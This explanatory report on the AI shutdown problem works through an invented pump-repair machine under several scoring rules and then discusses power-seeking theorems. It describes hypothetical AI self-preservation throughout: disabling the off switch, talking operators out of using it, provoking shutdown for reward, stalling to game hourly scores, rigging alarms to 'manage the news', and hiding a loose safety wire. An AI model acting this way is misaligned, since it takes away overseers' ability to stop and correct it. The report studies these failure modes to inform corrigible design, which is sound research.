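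Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limited agent, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the need for it with a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and which places no value on avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the things human mechanics do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, for example the top tenth, in proportion to their base probabilities.

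Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one mechanic in 10,000 would disable the off switch, the machine has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on each repair. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But the risk grows with repetition. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per repair, the machine has a 63% chance of disabling the switch at least once over 1,000 independent repairs.

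*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a formal result for a related agent, which picks at random among states where it has observed a high reward. If only a small fraction of states show a false reward, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward is close to zero. Randomizing helps because false rewards tend to lie in the states a maximizer would seek out. It would not help if they were scattered at random. Disabling the off switch is the kind of action that randomizing helps avoid, since few mechanics would do it but a maximizer would rank it near the top.

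How safe and useful a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. If the distribution gives equal weight to every plan the machine could carry out, plans that disable the switch may be common, and Turner and Tadepalli's result applies to quantilizers too. If it follows human mechanics closely, the machine will be safer but will rarely manage a repair that good mechanics could not. *Embedded Agency* also notes that nobody has said how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Still, according to Arbital, quantilizers have one clear advantage over satisficers, which would accept rewriting themselves into maximizers as readily as staying as they are.

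### Making effort costly

People often stop looking for a better plan because looking is tiring. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes to give machines a similar reason to stop, by penalizing an agent for thinking. Its example is a slot machine that prints tickets with random values between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as he likes, at a cost of c each, but can cash in only the best one. If his best ticket so far is worth x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and by (1 − x) / 2 on average when it does. The expected gain from another ticket is therefore (1 − x)² / 2, and he should stop once this is no larger than c.

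(1 − x)² / 2 ≤ c

If a ticket costs 0.02, the player should stop as soon as he has one worth at least 0.8. If it costs 0.5, he should not buy any. He is still maximizing his total payoff, but because each ticket costs something, he accepts one that is good enough. Similarly, a pump machine whose payoff falls the longer it thinks might settle on replacing the seal before it considers the off switch. Its restraint would then depend on the order in which it thought of plans.

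The machine might also avoid the penalty for thinking by having something else do the thinking. The post warns that an agent that escapes the penalty this way goes back to full maximizing, and that if it has the same chance of escaping at every step, it will almost certainly escape eventually. Arbital raises the same problem for any limit on effort. The solution that takes the least effort may be to build a second AI to do the job, and that AI might not have such a limit.

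Penalizing the machine for each hour of work is no better in the pump example. If the repair takes the whole afternoon, a machine that leaves the switch alone works 3.5 hours on average, because the operators stop it after two hours in a quarter of cases. A machine that disables the switch always works four hours, including the 15 minutes spent disabling it. Disabling the switch gains it 0.15 for an extra half hour of work, so only a penalty above 0.30 per hour would deter it. But at any penalty above about 0.17 per hour, the ordinary repair isn't worth starting. So any penalty low enough for the machine to repair the pump without interfering is too low to deter it from disabling the switch.

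### Doubt about having tried enough

All this assumes that the machine knows when it has met its goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker can never be certain that it has, so it keeps checking. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies the same argument to the broomstick in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which can't be certain that its cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

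An agent can doubt its own past efforts in the same way. Suppose the pump machine's goal is to work on the pump for at least two hours, whatever the result. When its clock shows two hours, it is 98% sure that it has met the goal, and ten more minutes of work would make it 99.9% sure. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 25% chance that the operators stop it at two hours, before it can work those extra ten minutes.

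0.75 × 0.999 + 0.25 × 0.98 ≈ 0.994

A machine that needs only two hours of work, and doesn't care whether the pump ever runs, can be 99.9% sure of getting those two hours if it disables the switch. So even this machine gains about 0.005 from disabling it, compared with 0.15 under the outcome goal. A slight preference for leaving the switch alone would outweigh the smaller gain.

Doubt matters more when the goal requires the best plan, because the machine can rarely check every plan. It might find a better one by thinking more, which gives it a reason to gain computing power. A goal that requires only the best plan the machine has considered would remove this reason, but the machine could then meet the goal by comparing its first idea with a worse one and stopping.

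A threshold handles doubt about past effort well. Arbital suggests that the broomstick could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, fill the cauldron and stop. The pump machine would meet the same threshold without touching the switch, though the threshold wouldn't prevent it from disabling the switch or continuing to work. Requiring the machine to *stay* confident would be a mistake. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one participant had tried to design an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Once such an agent reached the threshold, it would blind itself or turn itself off to avoid learning anything that would lower its expected utility.

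Penalising effort also works better here than it did with the outcome goal. Disabling the switch would add about 18 minutes of activity on average, including the extra checking, so a penalty of 0.02 per hour would outweigh the 0.005 that the machine would gain. Two hours of work would still be well worth doing under the same penalty. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an agent that solves puzzles, checks its answers up to a point and then does best by using no more computing power, which might mean shutting itself down. If the puzzle is too hard or the penalty too high, the agent may do best by giving up as soon as it sees the puzzle.

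## How an interrupted attempt is counted

The designer of the pump machine has to decide how to score half an afternoon of trying if the operators then interrupt it, and that decision largely determines whether the machine has a reason to disable its off switch. An attempt could count in full as soon as it begins, by the hour, or only once the machine has finished a set procedure, whether or not the pump then works. The designer could also use as-if-uninterrupted scoring, which judges an action by how well it would have served the goal if nobody had interrupted the machine.

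The scores in the table are original calculations from the invented pump figures. The last column gives the chance of interruption above which the machine gains by disabling the switch.

| What counts | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch first | Disabling pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working pump (the outcome goal) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Having begun | 1 | 1 | never pays |
| Hours spent trying | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.125 |
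| A finished procedure | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| The chance of a working pump had nobody interrupted | 0.80 | 0.75 | never pays |

### Counting an attempt once it begins

As before, a machine that only has to begin is certain to score 1 whatever it does about the switch, unless it has to wait. Suppose the pump is too hot to touch for the first hour, and there is a 0.05 chance that someone stops the machine during that hour. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch as soon as the hour starts, it scores 1 and loses nothing, because it has no other work to do.

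A slight preference for leaving the switch alone would outweigh a gain of 0.05. But the gain grows the longer the machine waits to begin. If every hour carries the same risk, a machine that waits ten hours has a 0.60 chance of beginning. It would then gain 0.40 by disabling the switch, more than the 0.15 it gained under the outcome goal.

How much the wait matters depends on whether preparation counts as beginning, as it does in the permissive sense of trying that Holguín and Lederman study. The wait matters a great deal if the machine has to touch the pump to begin, but not if picking up a spanner is enough, because the machine can do that while the pump cools.

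Better tools add nothing to the machine's score once it can begin. Until then, it has a reason to secure whatever it needs for the first step, including the pump. For example, it would gain by keeping out a mechanic who might repair the pump during the waiting hour.

Repeated attempts restore the incentive to avoid shutdown, even without a wait. Suppose the machine scores 1 for each attempt it begins, with one pump every afternoon for ten days, and an interruption switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it begins about 3.8 attempts on average.

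1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹ ≈ 3.8

If the machine disables the switch, it begins all ten. It has no incentive to do so if the operators always let it start again the next day. Designers who use this rule therefore have to decide whether the goal covers one attempt or many, and operators have to consider how long their interruptions last.

A machine with only one attempt to make would lose everything by shutting itself down before starting. Once it has started, it would neither gain nor lose anything by shutting down.

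### Counting hours

Under a rule that counts hours spent trying, a machine that leaves the switch alone scores 3.5, its average working time. If it disables the switch, it spends 15 minutes doing so and 3.75 hours on the pump, so it scores 3.75. (This follows Ludwig in treating disabling the switch as preparation. If those 15 minutes also counted as trying, the score would be 4.) The gain of 0.25 hours is a sixteenth of the four-hour maximum, so the incentive is weaker than under the outcome goal. A machine that expected the operators to interrupt one repair in ten would disable the switch under the outcome goal but leave it alone under this rule.

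Worse, the rule rewards the machine for never finishing. If it could repair the pump in three hours, it would score higher by working slowly, or by loosening each bolt after tightening it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The pump machine would be prolonging a reward rather than putting off a loss, but in both cases the score is better if the task never ends.

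Longer attempts also make the switch more important. If the machine can drag the job out to 40 hours and the operators still interrupt halfway with probability 0.25, it works 35 hours on average with the switch intact and 39.75 with it disabled. The same 15 minutes of sabotage now gains the machine a net 4.75 hours of work.

The designer could stop the stalling by giving full credit to a machine that repairs the pump early, but that adds a reward for success, which partly restores the outcome goal. Another remedy is to penalize time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated warehouse in which an agent gets 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one for every step, to encourage it to finish sooner. The agent must cross a cell that stops it half the time, unless it takes a longer path and steps on a button that disables the interruption. Because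 a stopped agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, which can take 100 steps, the time penalty gives it an extra reason to press the button.

The charge would have the opposite effect if it ended at shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes total reward. In the paper's model, a dead agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, which amounts to a reward of 0 from then on. If its other rewards are positive, the agent avoids certain death, and if they are all negative, it seeks death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it changes them because the reward for being dead stays at 0.

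This suggests a variant in which the machine loses a point for each idle hour instead of gaining one for each hour of work, and hours after shutdown count as 0. The machine would score 0 if it worked until someone stopped it, but would lose 0.25 points if it left the pump to disable the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. But it would also score 0 by switching itself off at the start of the afternoon, so it has no reason to repair the pump. Under the original rule it would never switch itself off, because every further hour of work adds to its score.

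Under the hourly rule, the machine benefits only from resources that keep it running and supplied with work, such as batteries, spare parts for itself and more broken pumps. If it spent an hour fetching better tools, it would only lose an hour of trying. Hours add up over repeated attempts, so without a cap the machine always gains from operating longer, and a permanent shutdown takes away all the hours it could still have worked.

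### Counting only a finished procedure

An engineer might prefer to write down a procedure, such as draining the pump, replacing the seal, tightening the bolts and running a test, and count the attempt if the machine completes every step. This goal gives the machine a stronger reason to disable its switch than the outcome goal does, even though the pump doesn't have to work. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.75 and disabling it scores 1, a gain of 0.25, compared with 0.15 under the outcome goal.

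The outcome goal gives a weaker incentive for two reasons. First, some interrupted repairs would have failed anyway, so avoiding a 0.25 chance of interruption raises the expected score by only 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Second, the time spent on the switch makes the repair worse, which reduces that gain by another 0.05. Neither reason applies when only finishing the procedure counts, because an interruption always lowers the score from a certain 1 to 0, and a hasty repair scores as well as a careful one.

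The gap widens when the task is nearly hopeless. Suppose the pump is so badly damaged that the machine has only a 0.08 chance of success without interruption, or 0.075 if it spends time disabling the switch. Under the outcome goal, disabling the switch raises its overall chance of success from 0.06 to 0.075, a gain of 0.015. A machine that only has to finish the procedure still gains 0.25.

These figures assume that the procedure fits into 3.75 hours. If it needs all four hours, a machine that disables the switch cannot finish and scores 0. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone, though it would gain from getting more time. If the machine can rush through the steps in under two hours, it can finish before the operators arrive and score 1 with the switch intact. The operators would get a poor repair but keep control of the machine. If a designer sets minimum times for the steps to prevent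 rushing, the machine can be interrupted again.

Under this rule, tools are useful to the machine if they help it finish or finish sooner, and parts are useful if a step requires them. A machine that has to fit a new seal has a reason to get one and perhaps keep a spare, but no reason to look for a better seal.

The chance to try again considerably weakens the incentive to disable the switch. If the machine needs to finish only once and can start afresh the next afternoon, its chance of finishing is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. Disabling the switch then raises that chance by 0.0625. But if every finished procedure adds to the score, a later attempt can't make up for an interrupted one.

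A machine would not switch itself off partway through the procedure, because it would lose the full score of 1. The designer could make switching off the last step, which gives the machine a reason to shut down after the work but not before. If an interruption also counted as finishing, the machine would score 1 either way and have no reason to disable the switch. But if work carried any penalty, however small, the machine would gain by provoking the operators into stopping it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately cause harm to get people to press the button.

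### Scoring as if nobody had interrupted

As-if-uninterrupted scoring rates each plan by its chance of success without interruption. Going straight to the pump scores 0.80, and disabling the switch first scores 0.75 because it takes time and no longer helps. The designer can therefore still demand the best available plan. Earlier, this demand made trying the same as achieving, but with this scoring it no longer does.

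The same change can correct a bias in a machine's choice of tasks. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so going outside earns it only 0.5 on average. It therefore learns to stay inside, although its owners would rather have the boxes brought in. If the robot ignores the interruptions, it compares 1 with 0.6 and goes outside.

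The phrase "had nobody interrupted" can refer to how often the pump works on afternoons when nobody interrupts, or to how often it would work across all afternoons if any interruptions were removed. In the pump example, both rates are 0.80 because the operators interrupt at random. The rates may differ if the machine can influence *when* the operators interrupt.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to an agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent's shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives the value it would expect given no press. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected value rises from 5 to 10, though the arm has no effect on the coin. They call this "managing the news" and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent it.

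The pump machine could do something similar. Suppose it can tell after an hour whether the repair will work, and it spends 15 minutes rigging an alarm that always brings the operators to stop it when the repair is going badly. The pump then always works on the afternoons when nobody interrupts, so the machine scores 1 under the first reading. It scores 0.75 under the second, because without the interruptions the bad repairs would continue and fail, and the alarm took time to rig. The machine therefore has a reason to rig the alarm under the first reading but not under the second.

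Leike and colleagues judge their warehouse agent only by its reward on uninterrupted episodes. They acknowledge that this measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and that it could introduce a bias if used as the agent's objective. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) comes closer to the second reading. It lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, and scores each action as though the agent had refused, even when it accepts. One training method based on this idea, from *Enter the Matrix* (2017), lets an interrupted agent carry on in a simulation.

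As-if-uninterrupted scoring does not reduce the incentive to gain resources, and can strengthen it. Under the outcome goal, fetching better tools gained the machine only 0.075, because in a quarter of cases the operators would stop it before the tools helped. With as-if-uninterrupted scoring, it gains the full 0.10. Hudson's method has the same limitation, since it is designed to keep the agent's other actions as they were under the original goal. An agent that had reason to take tools from another workshop under that goal still has reason to do so under the new one.

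A machine that makes repeated attempts may still have a reason to avoid shutdown if the designer ignores interruptions only within each attempt. Suppose the machine has a second pump to repair tomorrow, and an interruption today would switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.80 for today's pump but has only a 0.75 chance of still being on to try tomorrow's.

0.80 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 1.40

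If the machine disables the switch today, it scores 0.75 + 0.80 = 1.55, so the incentive to disable it returns. To remove that incentive, the designer also has to score tomorrow's attempt as if nobody had switched the machine off today. Leaving the switch alone then scores 1.60 and is again the better choice.

A machine that switches itself off before it repairs the pump scores 0, because only a stop by an outsider counts as an interruption. But if the designer subtracts a small penalty for each hour the machine *actually* works, the machine can keep its 0.80 and reduce the penalty by provoking the operators to stop it. The designer can prevent this by calculating the penalty, like the score, as if nobody had interrupted.

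### Having no reason to resist and having a reason to accept

A machine that has no reason to disable its off switch may also have no reason to keep it working. But Soares and colleagues want an agent to tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to turn it off, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Suppose the pump machine notices that the wire to its off switch has come loose, and telling the operators would take five minutes. Losing that time would lower its as-if-uninterrupted score from 0.80 to about 0.783, so it doesn't report the loose wire.

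The machine may also fail to prepare for being stopped. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list "effective disbelief" among the aims of such methods, meaning that the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. Suppose one way of repairing the pump succeeds with probability 0.80 but floods the workshop if the operators interrupt halfway, while a safer way succeeds with probability 0.78. A machine that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it chooses the first way. Adding a large penalty for floods would not help, because the machine plans as if there will be no interruption and therefore no flood.

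Soares and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent designed to be indifferent to its shutdown button. If the agent writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button, however bad the consequences if it doesn't stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an improvement called causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's choices as if someone had set the shutdown instruction from outside. The agent still gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it gains by preparing to follow it. It would have a reason to choose the safer repair if its goal penalizes floods. It still has no reason to make sure the humans know enough to give the right instruction.

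When the operators ask the machine to stop, as-if-uninterrupted scoring gives it 0.80 whether it obeys or refuses. Hudson breaks this tie with a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.01, a machine that repairs the pump and would accept a request to stop scores 0.81, one that repairs the pump and would refuse scores 0.80, and one that first disables the switch scores at most 0.76.

The machine must get the bonus for choosing to accept a stop request, whether or not one ever comes. If it were rewarded for actually being stopped, it could gain by getting itself stopped. Suppose the reward is 0.20, and the machine can guarantee being stopped by spending 15 minutes alarming the operators. It would then score 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95, compared with 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.85 for continuing the repair. In Hudson's example, an agent rewarded for shutdown turns back on its path to trigger another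 request.

A tiny bonus for accepting shutdown is enough only because refusing gains the machine nothing under this scoring. When refusing does benefit the machine, the incentive to accept has to be larger, and no finite amount is enough for every case. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so, according to the paper, the designer must rank the command above every other objective.

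Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI has every reason to accept shutdown, but it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the more practical objection that an agent which shuts itself down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but not very useful.

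An agent can also avoid shutdown while obeying every shutdown request it receives. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether AI agents comply once a request arrives, and acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. A pump machine that always obeyed the switch but talked the operators out of using it would also pass.

### Why a tie gives weak assurance

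If an attempt counts as soon as it begins, the machine scores 1 whether or not it disables the switch. Its goal neither favours nor opposes sabotage, so any other consideration can decide the choice. Suppose training has left the machine with a slight extra preference for working pumps, worth 0.001 per pump. Disabling the switch then gains it 0.00015, which is enough to tip the choice towards sabotage.

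The idea of making an AI indifferent to its own destruction goes back at least to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI that cared about the outcome would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how fragile indifference can be. In one example, an AI with a faulty reward function receives as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. The humans can shut it down if avoiding the shutdown button is slightly worse for the AI than approaching it. If avoiding the button brings a trivial gain, the AI avoids it and the humans lose 50 points. Carey thinks such a gain is as realistic as a loss, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts.

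One could try to keep the AI exactly indifferent by adjusting its reward for every such gain. Carey objects that the AI's choice would then often be undefined, since nothing would favour one action over another. Letting humans break the ties doesn't help much, because the AI would have to defer to them whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

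Choosing at random is another way to settle a tie. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about how long they operate. A perfectly neutral agent is equally likely to bring about each length of run available to it. This removes the bias towards longer runs, but it doesn't make the agent choose the shorter one. With other training methods, the result depends on the algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some common algorithms produce agents that ignore interference with their actions, while others produce agents that learn to avoid it if it lowers their reward.

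As-if-uninterrupted scoring gives better assurance in the pump example, because the machine loses 0.05 by disabling the switch. But that margin comes entirely from the 15 minutes of lost work. If the machine could disable the switch instantly, both options would score 0.80. If mending the pump with wire from the switch raised the machine's chance of success to 0.81, it would take the wire, with or without a bonus for accepting requests. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure disrupting the channel for shutdown requests always lowers the agent's score at least a little.

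## What the power-seeking theorems say about goals over actions

The pump calculations show what one machine would gain under a few scoring rules, while the theorems on power-seeking cover far more goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments most reward functions favour staying in operation and keeping options open. Turner later extended the result and found that this tendency disappears if an agent's goal can depend on its own actions as well as on what it observes. Attempt goals depend on what the agent does, so they seem to fall under this exception. But the exception assumes that an agent keeps choosing actions after it is shut down, which a machine that is off doesn't do.

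### How to measure power

The theorems describe an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives every state a number. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one received now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

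Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure an agent's power in state s, they take a probability distribution over reward functions, work out how well an optimal policy would do under each function, and average the results.

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s, and E is the average over reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

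Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave the shutdown state keeps receiving that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

The measure assumes perfect planning, which can give odd results. Some way of choosing a lottery ticket would pick the winner, so the measure implies that you have the power to win the lottery, though we wouldn't normally say you do. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. An agent could then gain power just by learning more about its environment.

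The option with the most power isn't always the best one for an agent. In one small environment, a move that keeps three resting places within reach has a power of 3/4, while a move that keeps only two of them has a power of 2/3. But the first move is a longer route to those two, so an even slightly impatient agent makes it only if the third place is the best, which happens a third of the time.

### What "most reward functions" means

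These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward only the shutdown state, that state has more power than any other. Turner and colleagues used symmetry to get a claim that didn't depend on one choice of distribution.

Reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a family of variants, which Turner and colleagues call an orbit. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many variants agree with it as contradict it, leaving ties aside. "Most" can therefore include an even split. Each variant counts equally, so goals that engineers are likely to build get no extra weight.

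Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the count with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A fruit gets the 10 in four of them and death gets it in the other two, so survival is optimal under twice as many assignments as death.

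The proof swaps values between endings instead of listing the assignments. For any utility function that favours death, swapping death's value with the cherry's produces one that favours going right, and swapping it with the apple's produces another. No two of these swaps produce the same variant, so at least twice as many variants favour going right as favour death. The symmetry comes from the environment, where the right-hand side contains two copies of the single ending on the left.

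The same reasoning applies to choices that have nothing to do with danger. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. If an agent takes the one with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many variants favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down, only because moving down is one action out of five.

Designers often model shutdown as a state with no way out. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any given resting state, most reward functions lead agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time to settle somewhere else. A robot might still pass through the centre of a room on its way elsewhere, but it can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

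The tendency to seek power depends on looking ahead. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and with independent random rewards every next state is equally likely to be the best. A commenter on Turner's work described a similar effect in chess programs that scored positions at random. A program that looked only one move ahead in effect moved at random, but programs that searched more deeply beat those that searched less, because they tended to reach positions with more legal moves. This fits the earlier finding that an agent with an attempt goal has no reason to disable the switch if the goal covers only the next step.

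### The pixel example

Turner's later example applies the counting argument to utility functions over whole histories. An agent watches a black-and-white image, and each of its actions flips one pixel. If it flips pixel 1 on its first step, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect the image. The utility function assigns a number to each observation history, the full sequence of images.

Turner's agent acts for 50 steps, but four pixels and three steps are enough to show how the count works. Suppose the image starts white and the agent must first flip either pixel 1 or pixel 2. If it flips pixel 2, it can flip any of the four pixels at each of the two remaining steps.

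4 × 4 = 16

Each of these 16 choices produces a different sequence of images. If the agent flips pixel 1, the image freezes and only one sequence can follow. When the values of any utility function are shuffled among these 17 histories, the frozen one is strictly best in at most 1/17 of the shuffles. So in at least 16/17 of them, survival ranks at least as high as death. With 50 steps, there would be 4⁴⁹ histories (about 3 × 10²⁹) after survival and still only one after death.

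The tendency is weaker if rewards are assigned to states and the agent stays in its last state indefinitely. Its average reward then depends only on the last image and on whether it is alive. The 16 histories lead to only seven final images, because flipping a pixel twice restores it and the order of flips doesn't affect the result. At least 7/8 of the variants then weakly prefer survival. Longer episodes don't strengthen the tendency much, because four pixels can form at most 16 images.

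An action-observation history also records what the agent did. Turner assumes that the dead agent keeps choosing pixels, although its choices no longer change anything. The frozen image can therefore appear with 16 different action sequences, as many as the agent has after survival. If we pair each history after death with one after survival and swap their values, every utility function that favours survival becomes one that favours death, and vice versa, so equal numbers favour each.

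| What the utility function covers | Possibilities after survival | Possibilities after death | Variants that weakly prefer survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the images | 16 | 1 | at least 16/17 |
| The last image and whether the agent is alive | 7 | 1 | at least 7/8 |
| All the actions and images | 16 | 16 | at least half, with strict preferences evenly split |

Turner concludes that the behavior of an agent with a randomly chosen utility function over actions and observations would look like "random twitching". His argument covers deterministic environments, though he doubts that randomness would create any interesting convergence. He suspects that caring about future observations produces convergent incentives, and he contrasts agents that do so with approval-directed agents, which choose actions an overseer would approve of.

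Turner points out that if a goal can depend on actions, a designer can easily make any sequence of actions optimal by giving it a value of 1 and every other sequence 0. With rewards for states alone, he thinks it is hard even to make Pac-Man start by circling the level counterclockwise. Designers don't choose goals at random, so someone who wants a machine to leave its off switch alone can benefit from writing its goal in terms of actions, regardless of what most goals of that kind would favour.

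### A machine that is off takes no actions

Turner's tie depends on 16 histories after death that differ only in what the agent chose once its choices had no effect. This is a reasonable description of a program that keeps running after someone unplugs its robot arm, since it can still send the arm different commands, but not of a machine without power, which sends no commands.

The next calculation is this report's own extension of Turner's example. It assumes that the machine has a single null action, "nothing", at every step after shutdown. If the machine flips pixel 1 first, only one sequence of actions can follow.

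flip pixel 1 → nothing → nothing

The image is frozen too, so there is only one action-observation history after death. There are still 16 after survival, so at least 16/17 of the permuted variants weakly prefer survival, the same bound as when the utility function covered only images. The bound is weaker if the interruption comes later. If the machine can make one more choice before it shuts off, there are 4 possible histories with the interruption and 16 without it, so at least 16/20, or 4/5, of the variants weakly prefer to continue.

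Turner's exception therefore covers interruptions that stop an agent's choices from having effects, but not interruptions that stop it from choosing. Disconnecting the pump machine's arm while its computer runs would fall under the exception, but cutting the machine's power would not, because the computer would stop too.

Turner drew much the same distinction in an online exchange about his theorems. A commenter imagined an environment with a complete log of the agent's actions. Every state would then reveal the agent's whole past, and no state would give it more power than another. Turner objected that the log would have to keep recording the agent's actions even after someone had blown up the agent, which he called supernatural. If the log were a security camera's recording, the agent could no longer affect it once dead, and the usual argument for avoiding death would apply.

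The commenter replied that the agent could be sealed in a box instead of destroyed, and the log would still record its choices. That works for a boxed agent, whose situation is like that of the unplugged arm, but not for an agent that has stopped choosing. Turner's result for action-observation histories depends on something like the log he objected to, since it distinguishes between 16 things that a dead agent might have done.

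In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney also treats a destroyed agent as having only one strategy, doing nothing, and adds that a surviving agent could do nothing too. If doing nothing leads to the same prospects either way, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more, so no utility function strictly prefers destruction. This is stronger than the null-action result, which allows up to 1/17 of variants to prefer destruction. But it requires a utility function that treats being off and choosing to be idle alike. An attempt goal might treat them differently, because a machine that chooses to be idle has stopped trying, while one that its operators switched off may deserve credit.

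Gallow reached a similar result for agents that can have desires about their own choices. On each day of a game, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. If there are ten prizes, one plan takes the first prize and nine begin by waiting. If the agent can commit to a plan, and its desires are random with each plan equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first prize only one time in ten. Letting the agent care about its own choices doesn't remove the bias against ending the game.

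Gallow also proved that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A commenter objected that the comparison should be between all the plans that begin with one action and all those that begin with another. The pixel example shows how both can be right. Leaving ties aside, the frozen history beats any particular surviving history in half of the variants, but it beats all 16 in only 1/17 of the variants.

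Keeping more choices open can be dangerous, however. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because more plans begin with playing. The pump machine's case is simpler, because shutdown would end its choices.

### Trying depends on expected effects

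The null-action calculation shows that goals over actions aren't generally exempt from the power-seeking results. It doesn't show that any particular attempt goal favours survival, because attempt goals aren't arbitrary functions of actions. Swapping the values of working on the pump and hanging up the spanner still gives a utility function, but not a goal of trying to repair the pump. On most accounts, an action counts as trying because of what the agent expects or intends it to do. For example, turning a spanner may be part of an attempt to repair the pump when it loosens one of the pump's bolts, but not when the machine does it in an empty room.

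This can restore the incentive to survive even where Turner found none. Suppose the goal is to try to make pixel 4 black by the last step, and the agent can keep choosing pixels after it dies. On Broersen's definition, extended to later results, an option is an attempt only if some alternative has a lower chance of success. After death, every option has a zero chance of success, so none is an attempt. If the agent survives, six of the 16 histories end with pixel 4 black. An agent that has to make such an attempt therefore prefers survival, even though survival and death lead to the same number of histories.

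Holguín and Lederman's account gives a different answer because they think people can try to do what they believe impossible. If choosing pixel 4 at least once counts as trying, whether or not the image changes, seven of the 16 histories meet the goal after survival and seven meet it after death. The machine can meet its goal either way and is indifferent between survival and death. But if shutdown stops it from choosing, it can't try on either account once it is off.

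Attempt goals may also be all-or-nothing, with utility 1 for trying and 0 for not trying. The majority for survival can then consist mostly of ties. The table gives original calculations for the 17 histories in the null-action version. Each row fixes the number of histories with utility 1, and the shares cover every way of choosing those histories.

| Histories with utility 1 | Strictly prefer survival | Indifferent | Strictly prefer shutdown |
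|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 |
| 2 | 15/17 | 2/17 | 0 |
| 9 | 8/17 | 9/17 | 0 |
| 16 | 1/17 | 16/17 | 0 |

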